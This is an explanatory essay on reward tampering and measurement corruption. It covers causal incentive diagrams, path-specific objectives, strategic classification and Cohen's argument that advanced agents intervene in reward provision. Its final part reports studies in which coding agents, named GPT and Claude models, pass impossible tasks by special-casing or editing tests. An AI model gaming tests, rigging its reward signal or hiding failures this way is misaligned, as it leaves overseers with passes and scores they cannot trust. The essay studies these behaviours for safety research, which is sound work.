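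The agent then maximises a path-specific objective. Write Z for the delicate variable, a for an action the agent is considering and ā for a default action. The score of action a is

U(a, Z(ā)),

the utility that would result if the agent took action a but Z had the value it takes under the default action. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one that defines a control incentive. The definition of a control incentive uses it to test the best action, while a path-specific objective uses it to score every action. Carey describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

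The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary reward maximiser barges the person into the river and then takes the short way. If the person's position is the delicate variable and is fixed at "on the path", the short way scores 0 whether or not the agent barges, so the agent takes the long way.

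The agent's actual reward falls from 10 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues don't consider this a mistake, because they assume the reward leaves out some of what the designer cares about. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent adapts and takes the short way. But a path-specific objective removes every reason to control the delicate variable, so the agent would also have no reason to pull the person out of the water, even if it could.

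The designer also has to choose what value to hold the delicate variable at. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its current value. The value must not depend on the agent's action, because that would bring the incentive back.

Several earlier proposals fit this pattern. The recommender with predicted clicks holds the user's preferences at their original value. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt describe "causal indifference", in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. It plans for a fixed mixture of worlds with and without the instruction and ignores its own effect on which one occurs.

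With all of these methods, the designer still has to choose which variable to treat as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call that choice "a complicated ethical decision", and add that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want an AI assistant to serve it again, and ask whether this counts as a change in what the person wants. If a designer declared the person's whole state of mind delicate and held it at its value before the meal, the assistant would plan as if a second breakfast were as welcome as the first. The designer presumably wants to protect the person's values and let their appetite vary, but she has to separate the two herself.

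### The robots with the error held fixed

In the running example, the measurement error E is the natural choice of delicate variable. The table shows the scores of the options from earlier sections when E is held at its starting value, which is 0 for the accurate camera and −2 for the camera that reads two points low.

| Camera at the start | Option | T | E | Reading | Score with E held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
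| Accurate | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | Work | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate | Rig the camera | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Accurate | Use the good polish | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Accurate | Use the cheap polish | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two points low | Work | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two points low | Work and repair the camera | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The robot now does worse by rigging the camera or using the cheap polish than by doing ordinary work. It still does better with the good polish, which still adds a point of shine to the reading. Repairing the camera now does exactly as well as ordinary work, so the robot no longer has a reason to repair it.

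The remedy handles the two polishes correctly, which no flag could do. Because the reading is a sum, fixing E makes every score the target outcome plus a constant, so the robot ranks its options by how clean they leave the floor. But the sum also makes the scores hard to obtain, because an owner who has only the reading of 5 can't tell whether to score it as 0, for a rigged camera, or 4, for the good polish. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one time step, though a simulator can compute them. To do this for the robot, a simulator needs separate values for the floor and the lens.

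The result also depends on how the designer drew the diagram. If she merged T and E into one state S, she can only hold S at its starting value of (0, 0). Every option then scores 0, so the robot has no reason to work. If she left out the error node and drew an arrow straight from the decision to the reading, the only variable between them is the floor. Holding the floor at 0 gives 0 for working and 5 for rigging, so the robot would still have a motive to cheat but no motive to clean.

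A more detailed diagram can help. In the diagram with separate nodes for the smudge on the lens and the taped-up picture, the owner can hold only the picture's effect at 0. Taping up the picture then scores 1, the same as doing nothing, while wiping the lens still scores 3 and cleaning the floor scores 6. If the robot could both clean the floor and wipe the lens, it would do so for a score of 8. The owner could remove the motive to cover the lens and keep the motive to repair it because she knew which node stood for cheating.

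Removing an incentive that looks like tampering can make an agent do worse at its intended task. In the fenced grid with two diamonds and one rock, the agent's incentive on the reversed weights led it to visit the user for a correction and then collect the diamonds, for an intended reward of 2. One remedy in the tampering paper is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, which Farquhar and colleagues class as holding a delicate variable fixed. If the agent plans the whole episode this way at the start, it scores the rock at +1 and each diamond at −1, so it has no reason to visit the user and collects the rock, for an intended reward of −1.

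### A longsword and a mace

Even if the designer chooses a sensible variable, removing the incentive on it may not change the agent's behavior. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, whose work on this problem Farquhar and colleagues cite, make this objection with an example from mobile games.

Suppose an AI system chooses opponents for new players and is rewarded for how much the players spend. It can match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive item. The beginner loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the item, and buys one. To prevent this, the designer treats the player's ranking of items as delicate and instead rewards the system for the purchases that a model predicts from the player's original ranking.

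This works if the opponents carry either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more and is no better. The beginner learns the same thing about swords from either match. The original ranking correctly rates the two swords as equally good, so a beginner using it would buy the cheaper one. The system therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Now suppose the expensive item is a mace, which is as good as the longsword but used differently. A beginner who loses to a mace overrates maces, but also learns something about how to fight with one. The prices in the table are invented.

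| Opponent's item | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player spends | Do the data include this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 | Yes |
| Mace | Mace | Mace overrated | 20 | Yes |
| Mace | Mace | Original | Unknown | No |

The new objective requires a prediction for the case in the bottom row, which never occurs. A model that explains spending by the ranking predicts 5, and the remedy works. A model that explains spending by the player's knowledge fits the data equally well but predicts 20, so a system with that model still chooses the opponent with the mace, as it did before the redesign. The system has no control incentive on the ranking, because in its model the ranking doesn't affect spending, but it does have one on the player's knowledge. Whatever teaches players about maces also makes them overrate maces.

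Rare cases might separate the two explanations, but they can also mislead. A player who is an artist might ignore the weapons' power and buy the mace for its looks. The system would then have its first example of a player with mace experience and an unchanged ranking, and it might choose every player's opponents based on that one example.

Carey and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if some variables act as "proxies" for others, because an incentive on one could lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the framework's developers agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from the agent's influence. By the 2021 paper, they had renamed the concept an "instrumental" control incentive, to distinguish control that serves the agent's goal from control that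 happens as a side effect.

The new name makes the claim more accurate but only partly answers the objection. "Side effect" suggests something haphazard, like scratches from a cleaning robot's brush. But the matching system picks the same opponent it would pick if it were trying to distort the player's ranking, so the player is misled in the same way and pays the same 20.

Another reply was that the diagram in the example was drawn oddly. It had no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to the player's spending, which implies that the choice affects spending only through the ranking and the knowledge. But an opponent who stole all the player's possessions would also increase spending, since the player would have to replace them. A better diagram would include a direct arrow for such effects and an arrow between knowledge and rankings. The designer could then see that knowledge is a second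 route and hold that fixed too. Since a path can be drawn with more or fewer nodes, depending on how detailed the diagram is, she could keep splitting further routes out of the direct arrow and fixing each one. Every step would leave the system less able to raise spending, until she might as well choose opponents at random.

The redrawing helps a designer see where else to look, but it doesn't supply the missing data. If she fixes both the ranking and the knowledge, the model has to predict the spending of a player who lost to a mace and learned nothing from it, and the data doesn't include any such player either.

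### Changes the agent has no reason to make

A variable can also change when the agent's model is correct. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. The simulation trains a population of recommenders and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with three versions of a path-specific objective, which all calculated scores with users' preferences held at a default.

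All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and none lost meaningful accuracy. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing users the topics they already prefer. Removing the incentive took away the extra reward for making users more predictable but left the reward for showing them what they like.

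Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that it is not harmed when the agent has no incentive to control it. They think this assumption may be reasonable for the code of a reward function, which engineers can isolate, or for political preferences, which already withstand competing attempts to change them. But they say it could fail if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them, because a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show it. They say stability is hard to prove, and a path rule can't establish it.

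The impact incentive in Carey's thesis covers such cases. It is defined relative to a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. Roughly, there is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can move the variable away from its value under the baseline policy by more than the threshold. The rule for graphs requires a directed path from the decision to the variable and another from the decision to a utility node, but the variable doesn't have to be on the second path.

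The robot with the good polish has an impact incentive on E even when its objective holds E fixed. Its best option gives an error of 1, compared with 0 for ordinary work, so the impact exceeds any threshold below 1. However, impact is measured as a distance, which doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. If the robots are again rewarded for the reading, the one that repairs a camera reading two points low and the one that adds two points to an accurate camera have equally large impacts on E, relative to ordinary work.

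A designer who wants to prevent even unintended changes can add a penalty for moving a variable away from a chosen value. Suppose we take the robot's score with E held fixed and subtract 2 for every point by which the actual error differs from zero. The good polish now scores 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for ordinary work. The robot with the low camera scores 1 − 4 = −3 if it only works and 1 if it also repairs the camera, so it repairs the camera. The penalty discourages corruption but not repair because the designer has specified zero as the right value for the error. Applying the penalty requires some way of measuring the error.

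Carey notes that such a penalty creates a control incentive on the variable it protects, because the variable now affects the agent's utility. The control incentive test therefore flags both a robot that keeps its camera accurate because of the penalty and a robot that rigs its camera for a higher reading. Carey favours path-specific objectives when the designer worries that the agent itself will manipulate a variable, and penalties when the designer has a clear idea of how the variable should behave and wants to prevent drift from any cause. For example, if political content creators are driving users towards extremism, a platform may want its recommender to counteract the creators, which gives the recommender a reason to influence users' views.

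### What a missing incentive rules out

An incentive can also disappear from a diagram without any change to the agent. Carey's example is Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the reward to expect from each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram's utility is the actual reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on the next state. A modeller could instead treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is no longer on a path to the utility and the incentive is gone. The physical system is the same in both cases, and any harmful effects on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

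A path-specific objective, by contrast, changes what training rewards. Suppose a designer correctly applies one, holding E at 0, to a robot that can either work (T = 3, E = 0) or work and also rig the camera (T = 3, E = 2). Both options score 3. The robot has no control incentive on the error, but it also has no reason to leave the camera alone. If it broke ties at random, it would rig the camera half the time.

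If rigging the camera also used a unit of battery that counted against the score, the robot would never do it, because it would score 2 instead of 3. If the diagram is right and the training process calculates the scores correctly, the missing incentive guarantees that the robot will not give up any reward just to change the error. It will therefore spend no battery on taping up a picture or wiping a smudged lens. But it will still use the good polish, because the floor comes out cleaner, and its owner will still read a 5 for a floor that deserves a 4.

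## Tests that compare the reading with the target

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a person who is supposed to press a button if an AI system seems to be behaving well. The button press is the system's entire reward, and the system tricks the person into pressing it. If the person is a tester whom the designers invited to look for faults, this is a clear case of wireheading. If he is instead a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want him to press the button so that he will leave, the system is doing what they want, even though its software and behavior are the same as before.

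In the running example, the reading M is 1 if the person presses the button. With the tester, the target T is good behaviour. The system behaves badly, so T is 0 and the error E is 1. With the inspector, the designers' target is the button press itself, so T always equals M and E is always 0. The path from the system's decision through the person's beliefs to the button and the reward is the same in both cases, and no arrow on it shows which variable the designers care about.

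The government would disagree with the designers because it sent the inspector to find out whether the system was safe, and the trick makes his button press useless for that purpose. The same reading can therefore be accurate for one person's target and corrupt for another's. Armstrong suspects that building AI systems that have little impact or accept correction also requires at least a partial description of what people want.

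Researchers have proposed several tests for comparing the reading with the target once somebody has specified the target. These tests give different results for the robot with the polishes and the robot that repairs its camera.

### Observed reward and true reward

Everitt and colleagues (2017) count any difference between observed and true reward as corruption. They measure an agent's performance separately, by its "regret", which is how much less true reward the agent earns than the best possible policy would.

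The accuracy of a reading and the quality of the outcome are therefore different standards. Suppose a robot with an accurate camera has all the options from the earlier examples.

| Option | T | E | Is the reading accurate? | Shortfall in T from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | Yes | 4 |
| Work | 3 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Use the good polish | 4 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Use the cheap polish | 2 | 2 | No | 2 |
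| Rig the camera | 0 | 5 | No | 4 |

The good polish gives the best outcome but an inaccurate reading, while idling gives an accurate reading but leaves the floor as dirty as rigging the camera does. An owner who only wants a clean floor should use the last column to compare them. But if she also hires a cleaner whenever the score drops below 5, she will want an accurate reading, because the shine adds a point and she would not hire one for a floor that should score 4.

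A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* defines reward hacking as any difference between the observed reward and the true reward or task performance. Under that definition, the robot with the good polish is hacking its reward, even though no other option would leave the floor as clean. One advantage of accuracy as a standard is that it distinguishes repair from rigging, since only repair brings the error to zero.

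Both standards require knowing the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a well-meaning agent that tries to infer it by treating observed rewards as evidence can fail badly, even if at most two states are corrupt and most states have a fairly high true reward.

The construction with six states, which we can think of as rooms, has observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The robot can't tell which rooms have faulty sensors, so it has to settle on one room, and the one with an observed reward of 1 seems a sensible choice. But in another possible world with the same observations, that room's true reward is 1/6, and the room with an observed reward of 1/6 has a true reward of 1. In that world the robot loses 5/6 of a point at every step. This is the largest possible loss with these rewards, so an agent that simply chased observed rewards would do no worse.

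The robot makes this mistake because it learns a room's reward only by standing in that room, so it has no other evidence to check a faulty sensor against. Everitt and colleagues suggest "decoupled" feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a person could occasionally give the agent a careful evaluation of a situation it is not in.

If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can observe every state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote always gives the true reward. Suppose cameras in three rooms can all see the kitchen, and at most one is faulty. If they give the kitchen scores of 0, 0 and 5, its true score must be 0. A single state that the designer knows to be safe would also be enough.

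The agent has to assume the limit on faulty states without being able to check it, because if all three cameras are wrong in the same way, their readings look the same as they would if all three were right. Everitt and colleagues think such a limit is plausible for faulty sensors, but that other errors, such as an irrational supervisor's, probably need different assumptions. The limit would be wrong for a robot that could rig two of the three cameras.

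### Whether the agent would do it anyway

Another approach is to ask about the agent's reasons. As we saw earlier, the robot would still use the good polish, but not the cheap one, if the polish had no effect on the error. The full definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses a similar question but gives a less favourable answer about the good polish.

The basic test for intent is whether an alternative action would become just as good if it were certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

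This test doesn't work well for people who have several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough to make her donate. Under the full definition, an agent therefore intends every outcome in a set if those outcomes would together make the alternative just as good and none of them could be left out. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but this plays no part in her decision, so she doesn't intend it.

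The table applies the full definition to the robots, with ordinary work as the alternative. The middle columns show what ordinary work would be worth if it were guaranteed to have the same T, the same E or both.

| Robot's choice (T, E) | Utility | Work with the same T | Work with the same E | Work with both | Intended effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good polish (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | T and E together |
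| Cheap polish (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | E |
| Work and repair the low camera (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | E |
| Work and rig the accurate camera (3, 2) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | E |

If ordinary work had only one of the good polish's two effects, its value would rise only to 4, so it needs both to reach 5. Under the full definition, the robot therefore intends to inflate its score as well as to clean the floor. This seems a fair description of its motives, since a robot rewarded for the reading values a point of shine exactly as much as a point of dirt removed. But an owner who wanted a test that permitted the good polish would have to use the simpler version, which checks whether the robot would still choose the polish without its effect on E. Neither version separates repair from rigging, because the robot does each only to change the error.

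Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the cheap polish removes four points of dirt and has no effect on the camera. It then uses the polish without intending any error. The owner gets the same dirty floor and inflated score as she would from a robot that knew what the polish actually does.

This approach lets researchers test for intention without knowing an agent's goal. They fix an outcome and check whether the agent changes its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* applies this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to go there. An agent trained with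 coins in many different places did change its route.

The robot's owner could run a similar test by fixing the camera's error at 2 and seeing whether the robot still used the cheap polish. To apply the full definition, she would also have to test other combinations of outcomes, which the paper concedes is infeasible. A practical test would therefore probably be closer to the simpler question, which permits the good polish.

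Fixing an outcome can also change other things that affect the agent's behaviour. The paper describes a user who asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The extra sentence may have made it clear what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Taken literally, however, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make a bomb. Similarly, if a robot changes its behaviour after its owner bolts down the camera, this may not be because it was trying to change the error.

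### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a decision rule when they know how it works. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that filters applicants for software jobs partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who know this may contribute more. They have improved if this makes them better engineers, but they have gamed the filter if it only makes them more likely to pass. The applicants are the agents, and the company's rule is the measurement mechanism.

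Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule produces as

average skill after people respond to the rule − average skill before.

If this is positive, the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise, it incentivises gaming.

To apply this to the robots, we compare the target outcome T under the robot's choice with T under some baseline. The good polish improves T compared with both idling and ordinary work. The cheap polish improves T by 2 compared with idling but worsens it by 1 compared with ordinary work, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. For job applicants, the natural baseline is how skilled they were before the company introduced its rule. A robot that its owner built to maximise a score has no such earlier state, so the owner has to choose the baseline.

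Repairing the camera does not change the floor, so it counts as gaming. The table compares this result with the others, using ordinary work as the baseline.

| Robot's choice | Is the reading accurate? | Would the robot prefer it without the effect on E? | Does the target improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good polish | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap polish | No | No | No |
| Work and repair the low camera | Yes | No | No |
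| Work and rig the accurate camera | No | No | No |

An owner who mainly wants a clean floor would presumably permit the good polish and the repair, and forbid the other two choices. None of the three columns alone separates the choices this way. She could combine the columns by permitting any choice that makes the floor cleaner, and any choice that leaves the floor the same but brings the error closer to zero. This rule works for all four rows, but it would also permit a polish that made the floor a tenth of a point cleaner and added 50 points to the reading. To rule that out, she would have to decide how much accuracy she would give up for a cleaner floor.

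### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

Applying the improvement test to a new rule requires predicting how people's responses will change the target. The hiring company may know that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects, but this could be because contributing makes people more skilled or because skilled people contribute more. Rewarding contributions raises skill only if the first explanation is right.

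Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that incentivise improvement could use it to discover the direction of causation. Suppose we know that skill and contributions are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We make skill the target, let people change only their contributions, and use the method to look for a rule that raises skill. If we find one, contributions cause skill, and if the method shows that none exists, skill causes contributions.

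We could work out every arrow in the graph by repeating this for each linked pair of variables. Records of past applicants alone are generally not enough to do so. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect, which is true for a broad class of models but not all.

Miller and colleagues conclude that designers who try to incentivise improvement without any causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed. They stress that they haven't shown that designing good incentives is computationally hard. A company could, for example, run an experiment to find out whether contributing improves people's skills.

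An owner with a correct causal influence diagram already has the arrows, so she might seem to have done the hard part. But another of Miller and colleagues' examples shows that the same arrows can produce either improvement or gaming. We can think of its variables as practice, skill and a test score, with arrows

practice → skill → score.

The company rewards only the score, which has no effect on skill. An applicant can change the amount they practise by p, which changes their skill by the same amount, and can push the score up directly by s, for example by memorising the format of the test. With invented numbers, suppose that each point of score is worth 1 to the applicant and that these changes cost

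½(p² − ps + 1.25s²).

The applicant does best with p = 0.5 and s = 1, at a cost of 0.5. Raising the score by the same amount without extra practice would cost 0.625. Because practice lowers the cost of raising the score, the applicant's skill rises by 0.5 even though the company rewards only the score.

Suppose instead that the two compete for the applicant's time, so that the cost is ½(p² + ps + 1.25s²). The best choice is then p = −0.5 and s = 1, so the applicant practises less and their skill falls by 0.5. The graph and the company's rule are the same in both cases, and only the costs differ.

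*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends this work to training a classifier. It drops the usual assumption in earlier research that people's true outcomes stay the same when they change their features to suit a rule, and it divides the variables into causal, non-causal and unobserved ones. Its learning algorithm has to account for how people change their features in response to the classifier and how those changes affect their true outcomes. A robot's owner similarly has to predict which polish the robot will choose and what that polish will do to the floor.

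Calling something "gaming" usually implies that it is bad. Miller and colleagues point out that this judgement tends to reflect the interests of whoever runs the system, and they cite researchers who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a decision rule.

### Does the reward come from the floor or the camera?

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out what the rewards are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that it can never be sure. When people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself.

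In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with the example of a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and an agent receives that number as its reward. The agent learns what the box displays only through the camera.

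The robots face the same problem. Suppose a robot with an accurate camera has only idled, which earned a reward of 0, and worked, which earned 3. These results are consistent with a reward that depends on the floor and with one that depends on the camera's reading. Rigging the camera, which the robot hasn't tried, would earn 0 if the reward depends on the floor and 5 if it depends on the reading. When the robot tries it, it gets 5, so its reward depends on the reading.

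The owner could try to correct this by inspecting the floor after the robot rigs the camera and entering a score of 0 by hand. This would show the robot that its reward isn't just what the camera sees. But the robot could still conclude that its reward is whatever number reaches its computer, since the owner's keyboard is now part of the measurement mechanism. Cohen and colleagues claim that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was what mattered.

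The robot doesn't even have to find this idea likely. Suppose it gives probability p to the explanation that its reward depends on the reading, has N steps left, and can undo the rigging after one step if it doesn't pay. If it always works, it earns 3N. If it tries rigging the camera, it expects

p × 5N + (1 − p) × 3(N − 1).

Trying is better when p is greater than 3/(2N + 3). With one step left, the robot has to think the reading explanation more than 60% likely. With 100 steps left, about 1.5% is enough, because the robot risks one step's points for a chance of earning two extra points at every step. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers go much further and say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

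That conclusion requires several assumptions about the agent, including that it has a wide enough range of actions to interfere with its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this doesn't hold for simple systems with restricted actions, though an advanced system with internet access might have many more options. If the robot can't reach the camera or anything else between the floor and its reward, cleaning the floor is its best action under either explanation. A correct diagram would then have no path from the decision to the error.

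Another assumption is that an advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any winnable contest. Designers could accept this and try to make tampering impossible rather than outwit the agent. That seems achievable for a floor-cleaning robot with a sealed camera, but much harder for an agent whose reward depends on people it talks to.

Designers can also change how the agent plans. Cohen and colleagues discuss several proposals, including myopia and risk aversion, and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only the next reward so, like the robot with one step left, it needs much stronger evidence before it will try rigging the camera.

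A risk-averse robot might score each option by the lower of the two explanations' predictions. Each option then gets the same score as when the robot's objective held the error fixed at zero, because the floor's cleanliness is the lower prediction whenever the error isn't negative. So the robot would choose the good polish and leave the camera alone. But this only works if the robot treats the floor explanation as plausible and can predict how clean an unfamiliar polish would leave the floor.

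Some critics question whether trained agents would try to get reward at all, and the hosts of Hear This Idea raise the same objection. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward, which doesn't necessarily produce an agent that cares about reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is some evidence for this, since it had learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin its designers wanted it to collect. This agent is very different from the idealised planner in Cohen and colleagues' argument, which reasons explicitly about where its rewards come from. But the CoinRun agent's designers couldn't have discovered the problem from its training scores, because the coin had always been at the end of the level, just as a robot that has never touched its camera gets high scores only when the floor is clean.

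## Coding agents graded by tests

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Developers often grade its work with tests, short programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. If every test passes, the agent earns a reward in training or a point in an evaluation. The analysis should be easier here than for a cleaning robot, because an engineer can read every file between the agent's edits and its reward. But as with the robot that has never touched its camera, an engineer can't tell from a log of passes how the agent earned them.

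### From an edit to a pass

Let D be the agent's edits, P the finished program, F the test files at the time of grading, and M the test result, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The utility U equals M. If the agent can edit any file in the project, two directed paths lead from its edits to its reward:

D → P → M → U and D → F → M → U.

The target outcome T is 1 if the program does what the task description specifies, and 0 if it doesn't. T depends on P, but no arrow leads from T to M, because the grading code only runs the program on the test inputs and never uses the description.

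Under the path rule, the graph admits a control incentive on the program, the test files, the test result and the reward, but not on T. In the robot's diagram, T was on the path because the reading depended directly on the floor. We can split P into the program's outputs on inputs that the tests cover and its outputs on all other inputs. Only the covered outputs affect M, so the agent has no control incentive on the others.

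*SpecBench* (2026) offers a way to measure how much this matters. In its 30 tasks, agents build software ranging from JSON parsers to operating system kernels, using visible tests of individual features. Held-out tests then check whether the features work together. But the missing incentive doesn't show that an agent is dishonest, because an honest agent's reward doesn't depend on the untested outputs either. An honest agent usually gets them right anyway, since writing a working program is often the easiest way to pass a good set of tests.

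### Four ways to turn a failure into a pass

Suppose an agent's work fails one test, so submitting it would earn 0. In each row of the table, the agent has one other option, which earns 1. The middle columns show what that option would earn if only the test files, or only the program, were the same as when the agent simply submits.

| Other option | Reward | If F alone changed | If P alone changed | Incentive on F | Incentive on P | T |
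|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a sound test | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Correct a faulty test that a good program fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Make the program recognise the test's input and return the required answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Fix the bug | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes | 1 |

An agent that weakens a sound test has the same flags as one that corrects a faulty test. The behaviour in the third row, which programmers call "special-casing", is a form of gaming because it leaves the tests intact, and it has the same flags as an ordinary bug fix. A designer who treats an incentive on the test files as the warning sign would therefore suspect an agent that corrects a test and miss one that special-cases a test.

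Giving the agent more options can remove the control incentives on both the program and the test. Suppose the program has a bug, the test is sound, and the agent can either fix the bug or weaken the test so that any program passes. Both options earn 1, so both are optimal. Once the agent has done one, doing the other as well would not change the reward. A control incentive has to exist under every optimal policy, so neither node has one. The graph still admits both incentives, and corrupting the test is one of the agent's two best options.

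### How often the tests are wrong

Tests are wrong often enough that correcting them is more than a minor concern. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and the grading code runs the project's tests on the model's fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that engineers checked by hand to screen out unfair ones.

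OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that many correct solutions lack. For example, one test imports a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but chooses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

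OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate for the full set is probably lower. But even if all the other problems are sound, 59.4% of the 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The share was 27.4% in an automated review with a final human check and 34.1% in a separate review by engineers.

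Broken tests can make scores too low or too high. Some fail good programs, just as the smudged lens made the robot's score too low. Others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the issue the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, the broken tasks they passed must make up at least roughly a tenth of the benchmark.

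A model can also pass a flawed test because it has seen the project before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. It passed without editing or special-casing a test, but a reader of the score would still have overestimated its programming skill.

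Models can't correct the grading tests in SWE-bench because they don't see them, but an agent working inside a software project can usually correct the project's tests. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) collected 22 genuine cases in which a test conflicted with the intended behaviour, drawn from issues and merged changes dated January to September 2026 in Python projects on GitHub. An agent that corrected such a test would be doing ordinary maintenance.

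### Tasks that an honest program can't pass

On a normal task, it is hard to tell whether an agent passed the tests legitimately. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tests contradict the task description. They used a language model to alter the tests for 349 SWE-bench problems and 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. A "one-off" version changes the expected answer in one test, so a test of a function that doubles numbers might require 5 for an input of 2. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

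As long as the test files stay the same, a program that passes now violates the description, so M = 1 implies T = 0. The prompt also told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

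Later experiments used newer models. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude models the altered LiveCodeBench tasks in a setup where they could edit the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, all of them one-off versions, and each time it did so by special-casing the faulty test. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one faulty test. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

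| Experiment | Model | Cheating rate | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, one-off SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 76% | Special-casing |
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | Several methods |
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Editing tests |
| Ghosh, one-off LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% (39 of 90) | Special-casing |
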